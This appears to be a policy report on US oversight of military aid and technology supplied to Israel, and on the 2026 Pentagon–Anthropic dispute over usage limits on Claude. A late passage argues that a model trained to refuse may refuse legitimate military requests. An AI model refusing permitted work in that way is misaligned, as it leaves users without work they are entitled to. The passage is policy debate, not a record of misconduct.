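The department's Leahy statute offers little support for this. It does not define "effective steps", which left Blinken some room to argue that dismissals and reprimands were enough. But if Israel still had to identify a path to remediation, it is hard to see how it was already taking effective steps.

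Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had reacted with outrage to news that the United States might bar the battalion, and vowed to oppose the move. Later in 2024, Blinken said the unit responsible for Assad's death was "remediated" and still eligible, according to Truthout's *State Department Office Finds Hundreds of Possible Israeli Rights Violations*.

The Netzah Yehuda battalion therefore kept its eligibility from the suspected violation through remediation. Ordinarily, a unit loses eligibility as soon as officials find that it committed a gross violation, which gives its government a reason to prosecute quickly. Israel never faced that pressure over the battalion. If the department made the same exception for every country, governments would have much less reason to deal with abuses before the next delivery.

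### The department's reasons and Blaha's criticism

State Department spokespeople said Israel faced the same standards as other countries and that the department complied with the Leahy law through "ongoing processes". Blinken cleared the first four units on the grounds that Israel had already held the perpetrators accountable. This could be a legitimate reason, since the statute is supposed to reward governments that punish abuse, but it is much less convincing when the sentence for an unlawful killing was community service.

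Department officials also told GAO that the war in Gaza was unusually difficult to investigate because Israeli forces regularly fought opponents who wore no uniforms in areas full of civilians, and because investigators struggled to get information. In May 2024 the department reported to Congress that Israel had not shared complete information about whether its forces had used American weapons in alleged violations. These are good reasons to expect slow decisions about airstrikes, but they don't explain the handling of Assad's death, which happened in the West Bank while Israeli soldiers were holding him.

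Blaha blamed a lack of political will. Blaha wrote that the State Department probably feared Israeli criticism and worried that barring a unit would disrupt talks on a ceasefire and the release of hostages. Blaha called the second worry far-fetched. Diplomats might reasonably disagree, but the department's Leahy statute has no waiver that would let the secretary fund an abusive unit to protect a negotiation.

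In *Except for Israel* (Blaha 2025), the former director pointed out that the department had barred thousands of units elsewhere, including some from Turkey, a NATO ally. This weakens any argument that the United States cannot apply the law to a close partner. However, Turkey may have had less political support in Washington, and the comparison doesn't show how strong the evidence was in each case.

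Blaha also argued that enforcing the law would have prevented much of the harm to civilians in Gaza, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2024). That is harder to establish, because the Leahy laws bar individual units, and Israel could have given the same missions and American weapons to units that remained eligible. There is also little clear evidence, as the earlier cases showed, that unit bans alone reduce abuse. A ban on many units at once might have had a much larger effect, but the United States has not tried this with Israel.

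DAWN's executive director, whose group supports the lawsuit, argued for such a ban in Just Security's *Why Palestinian Families Are Suing the State Department*. According to the article, probably no Israeli unit should receive American aid, because Netanyahu and the former defence minister Yoav Gallant commanded all Israeli forces and were responsible for widespread abuses. The director cited cases in which the United States had withheld aid from entire units in other countries because their commanders were responsible for abuses. Extending that reasoning to a prime minister would use a law about units to ban aid to a whole country, which is the purpose of the little-used 1974 law.

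### The inspector general's review

In October 2025, two American officials told the Washington Post that the inspector general's classified review of non-traceable aid, completed the month before, had found "many hundreds" of potential violations by Israeli units in Gaza. They said the department would need "multiple years" to examine them.

These allegations still needed review, so their number does not establish how many gross violations Israeli soldiers committed. It was the first time a US government report had acknowledged the scale of Israeli actions in Gaza that might fall under the Leahy laws, according to The Washington Post's *Classified US Report Finds Backlog*. The officials doubted that anyone would be held accountable, given the backlog and a process that deferred to the Israeli military. Neither the State Department nor Israel commented for the article.

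The legal publication Lawfare later obtained the review. McBrien reported in October 2026 that it had found a backlog of allegations against Israeli units more than 12 years long. The following month, *Inspector General Report Shows State Department's Unlawful "Israel Exception"* (Blaha, 2026) presented the review as further evidence that the department was not complying with the law.

More staff or a simpler procedure would shorten the backlog, because its length depends on how quickly officials work as well as on how many allegations they receive. In the meantime, a unit could receive American weapons for more than a decade before anyone decided whether it should have been eligible. By then, many of the soldiers involved would have left the army, and witnesses would be harder to find.

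GAO found a similar problem in the Civilian Harm Incident ResponseGuidance, a separate State Department process. The department created it in August 2023 to examine reports that foreign forces had harmed civilians with American weapons. It is broader than Leahy vetting because it covers accidents as well as crimes. Officials first decide whether the harm probably happened and probably involved an American weapon. They then look for breaches of law or of the transfer agreement, and finally draw up a plan of action.

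The department had expected to finish each case within two months. By 4 April 2025 it had received 634 reports, most of them about the war in Gaza, and had not completed the process for any case it considered credible. It had closed 54 because civilian harm or the use of American weapons seemed unlikely. Nine others had moved past the first stage, and 571 were still there, including 473 on which officials had not begun work.

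Part of the backlog came from a single submission containing 472 incidents. The other main cause was a shortage of staff. Officials estimated that each case took about 100 hours, and in December 2024 the department had five full-time staff for this work, plus some borrowed employees and interns. If each full-time employee works 2,000 hours a year, those five would need almost six years to get through the 571 cases, even if no new reports arrived.

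The true number of incidents was probably much higher, because only US government personnel could submit reports. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, had counted more than 8,000 potential incidents in the war by February 2025. GAO recommended that the department find a way to consider allegations from outside groups and work out how many staff it needed. The department agreed to look at staffing but said it would be impractical to consider outside allegations. Its objection is understandable because it can't process the reports it already has, but excluding those allegations also keeps the official backlog artificially small.

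The eleven senators asked Rubio to explain by 9 December 2025 how the department would clear the Leahy cases, what staff it needed and how it would make the process the same for every country.

### The lawsuit

On 17 December 2024, five Palestinian and Palestinian American plaintiffs sued the State Department for failing to apply the Leahy law to Israel. The case was assigned to Judge Ana C. Reyes of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (court docket, 2024). The plaintiffs sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge unlawful decisions or inaction by federal agencies, and argued that the department's failure was "arbitrary and capricious" (DAWN, *Palestinian Families Sue State Department to Suspend U.S. Military Assistance*, 2024).

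One obstacle is that American courts are reluctant to decide political questions, especially in foreign policy. DAWN's director replied that the Leahy law sets strict conditions on public spending and leaves no room for a political choice. This is a reasonable reading of the rule that a unit with credible information against it may not receive aid. But before that rule applies, the statute leaves it to the Secretary of State to determine whether the information is credible and whether the foreign government is taking effective steps.

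The argument about lists has the same problem. The secretary must give governments receiving non-traceable aid a list of barred units, and Blaha wrote in 2024 that the department had never given Israel one. The department could reply that it had no barred units to list. To win more than an order for quicker reviews, the plaintiffs would probably need a judge to reject the department's assessment of particular units, which courts may be unwilling to do.

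The court doesn't appear to have issued a final judgment. If it declines to hear the case, Congress would be the main remaining body that could force the department to change its procedure.

### What officials check after a transfer

The US Arms Export Control Act also requires the government to monitor weapons after delivery. As far as practicable, the monitoring must provide reasonable assurance that recipients use the weapons for the purposes for which they were supplied. The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme covers weapons transferred through the government, while the State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers direct commercial sales.

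Officials told GAO that neither programme was intended to monitor how recipients use the weapons. Golden Sentry inspectors visit a military to confirm that it still has certain equipment and stores it securely. If an air force dropped a bomb on a hospital, the programme would not examine the strike, even if the bomb had passed every inspection. GAO had previously found that officials investigated no allegations of unauthorised use of Pentagon equipment in Honduras or El Salvador between 2017 and 2021. Those allegations included reports that Honduran military police had injured and killed civilians with American rifles.

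In Israel, the Pentagon struggled even to track where weapons were. In December 2025, the DoD Office of Inspector General published its *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025), which examined the stricter checks that apply to designated items. It found that US Central Command and the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, which administers arms transfers, had not provided adequate oversight. Between October 2023 and April 2024, officials could not track 42 deliveries containing more than four million munitions, according to Defense News' *Over 13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025). Much of the equipment was already in use in the war.

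The Dayton Daily News reported that the United States sent Israel $13.4 billion worth of military support and that monitors failed to track or log some of it properly. The auditors were concerned that adversaries in the region might acquire sensitive technology. Because the audit assessed control over the weapons, its findings don't show whether Israeli forces used them lawfully.

The State Department rarely tells Congress about misuse of American weapons. The Arms Export Control Act requires a report when officials receive information that a country may have substantially violated the terms of a transfer. GAO found only one such report, about the Central African Republic giving American vehicles to a third party without permission in 2021. By a broader count, there have been more than 150 possible end-use violations worldwide, of which three were reported to Congress.

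In February 2024, the Biden administration tried to supplement these checks with a memorandum requiring countries that received certain American-funded weapons to give written assurances that they would obey international humanitarian law and not arbitrarily block humanitarian aid. In a report three months later, the State Department accepted Israel's assurances as credible and reliable, but also concluded that it was "reasonable to assess" that Israel had used American weapons in ways inconsistent with its obligations.

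The department paused no transfers because of the memorandum, although the administration held back one known shipment of 2,000-pound bombs. By February 2025, the department had received assurances from 67 governments and accepted 66 of them. It was still reviewing the last one when the Trump administration rescinded the memorandum.

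## Microsoft, Google and the Israeli military

In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some of its services to an Israeli military unit, seven weeks after a newspaper report. The United States appears never to have barred an Israeli unit from military aid, and the State Department's Israel forum can take half a year over one round of questions. Google also sells cloud computing and AI to the Israeli military, but its contract reportedly leaves it much less able than Microsoft to cut off services.

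### Microsoft finds no evidence of harm

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had risen sharply after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. According to the agency's later article in SecurityWeek, *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*, the military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to compile, transcribe and translate phone calls and text messages gathered through mass surveillance. The military then checked this intelligence against its own AI systems for choosing airstrike targets.

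After employees and members of the public raised concerns, Microsoft reviewed its work for the Israeli defence ministry with help from an outside firm it did not name. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. On 15 May, Microsoft (2025) announced that the reviewers had found no evidence that its technology had harmed anyone in Gaza or that the ministry had broken its terms of service. Microsoft confirmed that it sold the ministry software, professional services, cloud services and AI, including translation. It had also given Israel limited emergency help to rescue hostages in the weeks after the Hamas attack, approving some requests and refusing others.

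This finding was narrower than it seemed. Microsoft conceded that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on cloud services it bought from other companies. Even for Azure, interviews and company documents could show only what Microsoft's staff knew or had written down.

### Millions of calls on Azure

On 6 August the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call made a much more specific allegation. They reported that Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls onto Azure. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* cites leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with eleven Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources.

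The unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, had met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. Engineers from Microsoft and the unit then designed a separate area of Azure for it. Until then the unit could store the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, but with Azure it could store those of millions. Three intelligence sources said the collected calls had helped officers plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza and often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. Several sources insisted that the collection had also saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

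The leaked documents suggested that by July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units bought cloud services from Microsoft. The claims about airstrikes are harder to check than the storage figures because they come from anonymous intelligence officers.

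Microsoft replied that its work with the unit was about cybersecurity and that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had ever worked with it on storing or processing data. This denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it sold cloud services to the defence ministry.

### The evidence and the terms

On 15 August Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling, and said its standard terms prohibited the kind of use the Guardian had described. The same terms had bound the ministry during the first review, but this time Microsoft had a specific allegation to investigate.

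Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, said that investigators had searched Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and had not opened any of the ministry's files. They found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including evidence about the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

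Smith did not say the review had proved that the unit was storing intercepted calls. Microsoft seems to have acted on something close to the Leahy standard of credible information. It also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, a final update from June 2026. The ministry evidently did not persuade the company to reverse its decision.

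Smith thanked the Guardian and said that its outside sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. This is a fair explanation for what the intelligence officers revealed about airstrikes, but it is less convincing for the rest, because the reporters also relied on Microsoft's own documents, and the company already held the records that supported their story. The first reviewers may not have looked at those records or understood what they meant. A bill for a large amount of storage does not show what a customer keeps there, but an intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew the unit had run out of space for audio files, and that it was "pretty clear" what these were.

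The reporters told Microsoft what to look for, and the company's terms gave it a contractual reason to act. Because Azure runs in Microsoft's own data centres, Microsoft could disable the services without the ministry's cooperation.

### What continued and where the data went

The cut-off was narrow, and Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. In its 2026 summary, the company still listed cloud services and AI among the things it provided to the defence ministry. Press reports identified the unit as Unit 8200, but Smith did not name it and Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press whether the reports were right. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft also would not explain how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to one of the military's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions.

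Unit 8200 had probably moved the data before Microsoft acted. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* cites the Guardian's sources, who said that a Dutch data centre had held up to 8,000 terabytes and that the unit hastily moved the data after the August report. The sources thought it might be going to Amazon's cloud, but neither the Israeli military nor Amazon commented. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that Israeli officials told local media the unit had expected the cut-off and backed up its data.

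The same officials said the loss of Microsoft's services had not damaged the military's operational capabilities. They had an obvious reason to play down the loss, and moving thousands of terabytes at short notice must have been inconvenient. Still, nobody has produced evidence that the surveillance stopped. The cut-off ended Microsoft's own part in whatever the disabled services were used for, much as the UN ended its own part in the Congolese offensive by withdrawing in 2015.

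The open six-week investigation also gave the unit time to move its data. A faster suspension might have prevented this, but it would have cut an intelligence agency off from its own files based on a press report. Berger argued that companies that store such data must be extremely cautious about ending access. A supplier could reduce this problem by agreeing with the customer in advance that it may freeze new uploads and AI processing during an investigation, while leaving existing files accessible. The agency could still use calls it had already collected.

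### Microsoft's changes in 2026

Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026 and announced new human rights controls, as The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reported. It said it was:

- improving the review it carries out before signing national security contracts;
- re-examining how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States;
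- periodically reviewing its policies on acceptable use and national security as projects and political circumstances change;
- giving employees more guidance on how the policies apply and when to raise a question;
- letting employees report concerns about how customers use its technology, anonymously if they wish.

The reporting channel was already open by the time of the announcement, and it may be the most useful of these changes. Employees who worked with the unit were better placed to notice a problem than a lawyer reviewing invoices at head office. But some of them may not be free to report it, because an employee with a foreign security clearance can learn what an intelligence agency is doing and be forbidden to tell the employer. Microsoft did not say that this had happened in Israel, though it would explain why the company is reviewing clearances.

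The pre-contract review is closer to what the UN and the State Department do, but Microsoft has published no criteria for it. The company has not said whether reviewers will look at a particular unit's record, what finding would stop a sale, or who can overrule the reviewers. It said its human rights team was reconsidering what should trigger extra checks, especially in conflict zones.

In August 2025 Microsoft promised to publish the review's factual findings. The final summary repeats what Smith had already disclosed and adds almost nothing about what the unit did with Azure. The Decoder noted that nobody had examined the contents of the military's data, and that the summary did not mention staff departures at Microsoft Israel. The head of the subsidiary reportedly left during the controversy. The digital rights group EFF saw recent developments at Microsoft as a sign that some accountability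 was possible. Without an explanation from Microsoft, though, the subsidiary head's departure is weak evidence that the company held anyone responsible.

### What Google knew before it signed

Google examined the human rights risks of its Israeli contract before signing, and the main problems it found were in the contract's terms. Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal, Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government, including the military. In December 2020, while Google was preparing its bid, a company lawyer warned executives that winning would mean accepting a "non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". Israel could change the terms unilaterally, and Google would have almost no ability to sue for damages if Israel broke the rules on permitted uses, according to The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus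 Contract With Israel* (2024).

The following month, staff and outside consultants warned that Google's services could facilitate human rights violations, including in the West Bank. Google had hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to assess the deal. According to New York Times reporting in Deccan Herald (*Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*), BSR recommended that Google withhold AI and machine learning tools from the Israeli military and other sensitive customers, and carry out due diligence to ensure that customers used the services as intended. BSR also wanted the contract to include Google's AI principles, which at the time ruled out weapons and some surveillance.

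Google had kept its AI from sensitive customers in other countries but did not do so in Israel, and the Israeli government did not add Google's AI principles to the contract. Google's spokesperson said the company followed a consistent process for reviewing public sector contracts, which included checking them against those principles.

Before supplying the service, Google asked specialists about the customer and the likely uses, and got a clear answer. Microsoft has not shown that it did the same for Unit 8200. But BSR had no power to stop Google's deal. According to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025), the internal report said that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, would personally approve the contract with full knowledge of the risks. The UN policy, by contrast, requires refusal when the risk is high.

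### What Google can restrict or suspend

The Intercept reported from the internal documents that Google expected to have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used its services. Google could not restrict what information the defence ministry or the Israeli Security Agency moved to the cloud. Customers could use the services for any purpose allowed by the law that applied to them, and the contract was exclusively under Israeli jurisdiction. Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years, and Google would have little opportunity to leave.

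Google also agreed to set up a team of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information from the government that they could not share with the rest of the company. People inside Google could then know about an abuse while those responsible for human rights did not.

Reports conflict on whether Google can suspend service. According to Deccan Herald, the Israeli government agreed that Google could suspend customers who violated its terms of service and acceptable use policy. But in a report republished by The Wire, +972 Magazine cited leaked documents that bar Google and Amazon from imposing sanctions like Microsoft's, even if their own policies change. When reporters asked a lawyer at Israel's finance ministry in 2021 whether Google could ever end the service, the lawyer replied, "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no."

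Google may have a right to suspend a customer for narrow kinds of misuse, such as spreading computer viruses, but no practical right to cut off an intelligence unit over surveillance. In an internal report written after it won the contract, Google treated its acceptable use policy mainly as a rule against illegal content and viruses. It considered the risk of a breach relatively low because Israel's government "should not be posting harmful content itself". Where Google's terms conflicted with the government's requirements, the interpretation most favourable to the customer would apply.

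The contract documents on Israel's public procurement site also undercut Google's claim that its ordinary terms apply. The Intercept found that they state that only an "adjusted" version of the terms is in force. The finance ministry considers this version confidential, so outsiders cannot determine what it allows Google to do.

Google's reply has barely changed. A spokesperson told the Intercept that the company had been "very clear" about the contract and about the terms of service and acceptable use policy that govern it. The company declined to answer detailed questions about how much it can see or control, and it maintains that Nimbus is not directed at sensitive or classified military work related to weapons or intelligence. Although a defence ministry has plenty of ordinary office work to put on a cloud service, Google itself forecast that the ministry would pay it $525 million from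 2021 to 2028, more than twice as much as the rest of the central government.

EFF's *Google and Amazon* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Google had repeatedly promised to answer written questions about Nimbus, while Amazon had ignored them.

The Wire reported that Israeli officials worried activists would use European laws to sue the country's cloud suppliers and force them to end their business with Israel. The restrictions on Google and Amazon may have been a response to this concern. If Unit 8200 did move its data from Microsoft to Amazon, its new supplier has less power to cut off its services as Microsoft did. Berger expected that security agencies might avoid private suppliers, especially foreign ones, if such cut-offs became common. Agencies could also keep using private suppliers but insist on terms like those of Nimbus, which would leave the suppliers with very little leverage.

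### Did either company check the unit's record?

Neither company is known to have checked a unit's record before supplying it, the kind of check that the UN policy and the Leahy laws require. Google's advisers discussed the defence ministry, the security agency and Israeli conduct in the West Bank, but the reported documents describe no assessment of individual units or commanders. Such an assessment would have been of limited use because the contract let the government decide which of its bodies used the service, as with non-traceable assistance.

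Microsoft says it conducts human rights assessments of the whole company, particular products and sensitive regions. It also had some form of pre-contract review for national security work, but has not said whether anyone used it to examine Unit 8200 before engineers began designing the unit's part of Azure. The leaked summaries of the 2021 meeting with Sariel did not mention Palestinians, according to +972 Magazine. Microsoft says it believed it was testing cybersecurity. If so, a reviewer who relied on that description would have assessed the wrong use.

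A Leahy-style check might have cleared the unit anyway, because storing a population's phone calls is not among the main abuses American officials look for. The UN test is a little broader, because repeated lesser violations can also count. Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance addressed the alleged abuse more directly than either scheme. But a unit that fails Leahy vetting loses all covered assistance, whereas Microsoft disabled only the services it connected with the surveillance.

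Microsoft might have had more effect by refusing the work in 2021 than by disabling the service in 2025. The unit reportedly turned to Microsoft because military servers could not hold all the data it wanted to keep, so a refusal would at least have delayed the project. One source told +972 Magazine that buying servers would have been much cheaper than using Azure, which suggests that the unit could eventually have managed without Microsoft. By September 2025 the unit had used the service for about three years and had known for several weeks that it might lose access.

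## AI developers and the US Department of Defense

Israel's government had little power over Google and Microsoft beyond its contracts with them. The US government has much more power over an American AI developer. For example, it can tell the government's other suppliers to stop doing business with the company, and it can declare the company a danger to national security. In 2026 it did both to Anthropic, which had refused to let the Department of Defense use its Claude models for every lawful purpose.

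### What the 2025 agreements contain

In July 2025 the department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Reporters later sued for related documents and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published in September 2026.

The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The planned applications ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting" and automated decisions. The prototypes became the basis for tools on the department's classified networks.

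The companies also agreed to advise the department on its AI strategy, join it in simulated crises and forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products. In return for the companies' help, the department could brief them on its missions, threats and plans. A developer that receives such briefings is more likely than most suppliers to learn what its customer intends to do.

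The papers contain much less about limits on use. The Intercept described the broad purposes of the July agreements but no list of forbidden uses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that, by January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the department's platforms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

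In two documents, the US Department of Defense asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model refused military users' requests. The department and OpenAI both said that these were drafts released by mistake, and that the final contract had no such provision. If they were drafts, the department at least considered asking for one.

The government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February 2026. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but this is weak evidence that those companies agreed no oversight terms, because the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks. It also redacted descriptions of extra work that it had bought under later amendments. The Intercept did not report any terms on termination, so the only evidence that OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks the terms is still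 the company's own statement.

### Two limits and a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, even though the company's terms already included the two bans.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department of Defense discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a departmental AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a lawful-use clause, which lets a military customer use a model for any purpose the law allows. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

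Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company banned Claude's use in lethal autonomous warfare because the model was not reliable enough and a mistake could be grave. He defended the surveillance ban by arguing that AI had made things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

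Defense Department spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The dispute was therefore mostly about who would decide what counted as a forbidden use. For example, an official might consider it lawful to buy location data on a million Americans and have a model search it, while Anthropic might call that mass surveillance.

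According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, Anthropic offered in December 2025 to let officials call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of the bans. Michael described this offer as a demand for an approval role in military operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any control beyond its usage policy. Michael's objection to the phone call was still reasonable, because a commander under attack can't wait for a software company to decide.

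On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since Claude would have to be both a danger to the military and essential to it.

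Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Department of Defense and some others. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

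In his memo justifying the designation, Michael also complained that Anthropic had questioned the use of its technology during an active operation. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the appeals court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of its technology in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department before the blacklisting that the company did not object to the use. Due diligence begins with asking how a customer uses a product, but the department treated such a question as a reason to distrust the supplier.

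### The legal position in December 2026

The department had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and two courts have reached opposite results.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement statute for national security systems, 10 U.S.C. 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person might manipulate a product so that it fails to function, whatever the motive |
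| Why the department acted | Largely to punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Warning before the penalty | The Constitution required it | Notice afterwards was enough, given the urgency |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the department, by two votes to one |

The appeals court accepted that Anthropic had good intentions, but Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had shown that it could not access a deployed model to switch it off. Katsas replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The court thus treated the military's need for new models, which gives a developer some leverage, as evidence that the developer was a risk.

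In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that "manipulate" should mean deceptive conduct, because it appears in the statute beside words such as "sabotage". On this view, the law does not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. This seems the better reading, because stating in advance what a product won't do is nearly the opposite of sabotage, yet under the majority's reading it could make a supplier a security risk.

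The department's fear of undisclosed changes to a model is more reasonable than its treatment of disclosed ones. Lawfare summarised the government's argument that undisclosed guardrails, reflecting a company's private morality, could endanger soldiers and civilians. But the department and its cloud providers test each Claude model before approving it, and the California court noted that the government had not explained in the record why those tests would miss such changes. Tests could miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations, but this is true of every developer's models.

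The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that it allows the department to remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. The California court, however, ruled against Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic, and against the orders of eight other agencies to stop using its products. It stressed that the department was always free to choose another supplier.

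On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials backed the request and warned that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, DefenseScoop, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

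The department began replacing Claude before the litigation ended. In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). According to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news report relaying the BBC, the department had stopped using Anthropic's products by early October, about two months later than planned because so many systems contained Claude. The military could therefore replace Claude, but it took about seven months.

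The cost to Anthropic is harder to estimate. The company told the California court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the designation. The court blocked those measures in March, before most of the harm could occur. When the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation in April, it called the danger to Anthropic a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and gave more weight to the military's control over its AI supply during a war.

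### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI reportedly completed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day Trump and Hegseth announced the measures against Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". A company spokesperson told The Intercept that the signed agreement rules out using OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems or for high-stakes automated decisions.

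On paper, these limits are at least as broad as the two that Anthropic lost the department's business over. The department may have accepted OpenAI's clauses because they forbid only what law or department policy already forbids. It would then have given up nothing, and the clauses would fit Hegseth's order to put a lawful-use clause in every AI contract. Or the department may have wanted to punish Anthropic for arguing in public, as the California court concluded. Both could be true, and the redactions make it impossible to tell how much the wording mattered.

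Amodei was the harshest critic, calling the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published. He was writing about a competitor hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, so his description should carry limited weight. OpenAI's arrangement appears to give the company more contact with its users than Anthropic ever had. The February amendment lets OpenAI engineers work alongside government staff in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each region.

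Those engineers might notice a misuse that no one at head office could detect, but they might also be legally unable to report it, like Google's security-cleared employees in Israel. Without the oversight section, outsiders can't know whether OpenAI has solved this problem.

Google and xAI also made follow-up agreements for classified networks. The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release the agreements, and neither company answered its questions. They presumably contain lawful-use clauses because of Hegseth's order, but there is no good public evidence on whether they also contain exceptions, technical controls or a right to withdraw.

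### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The argument for the government begins with accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can ban a practice or refuse to fund it, and a court martial can jail an officer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was not elected. If Anthropic may forbid something that Congress allows, so may a company with much worse judgement, or one whose investors have interests in the other side of a war. Very few companies make the strongest models, so if they all adopted the same restriction, it would in effect be law for the armed forces.

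Soldiers also have to know what their equipment will do. A model trained to refuse certain requests may refuse a legitimate one that looks similar, perhaps while a unit is trying to work out where a missile is heading. Commanders can plan around a known limit, such as a rifle's range, more easily than around restrictions that depend on the supplier's opinion of the mission.

The supplier argues that refusing to sell something is different from giving orders. The department can still do whatever the law allows, using another company's model or one it builds itself. A developer also knows facts about its product that can't be settled by an election, such as how often it misreads an image. If the developer thinks the model will kill the wrong people, it has a good reason to keep it out of a weapon, even a legal one.

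Legality is a weak safeguard when the customer interprets the law for itself. Government lawyers may approve a surveillance programme in secret, and the people under surveillance may never learn enough to challenge it. Surveillance law may also not account for what new technology can do. If an agency may lawfully collect people's purchases, travel and messages from separate sources, a model can combine these records into a detailed profile of every person. An employee who thinks this is wrong can resign, and it would be odd if a company could not also decline the work.

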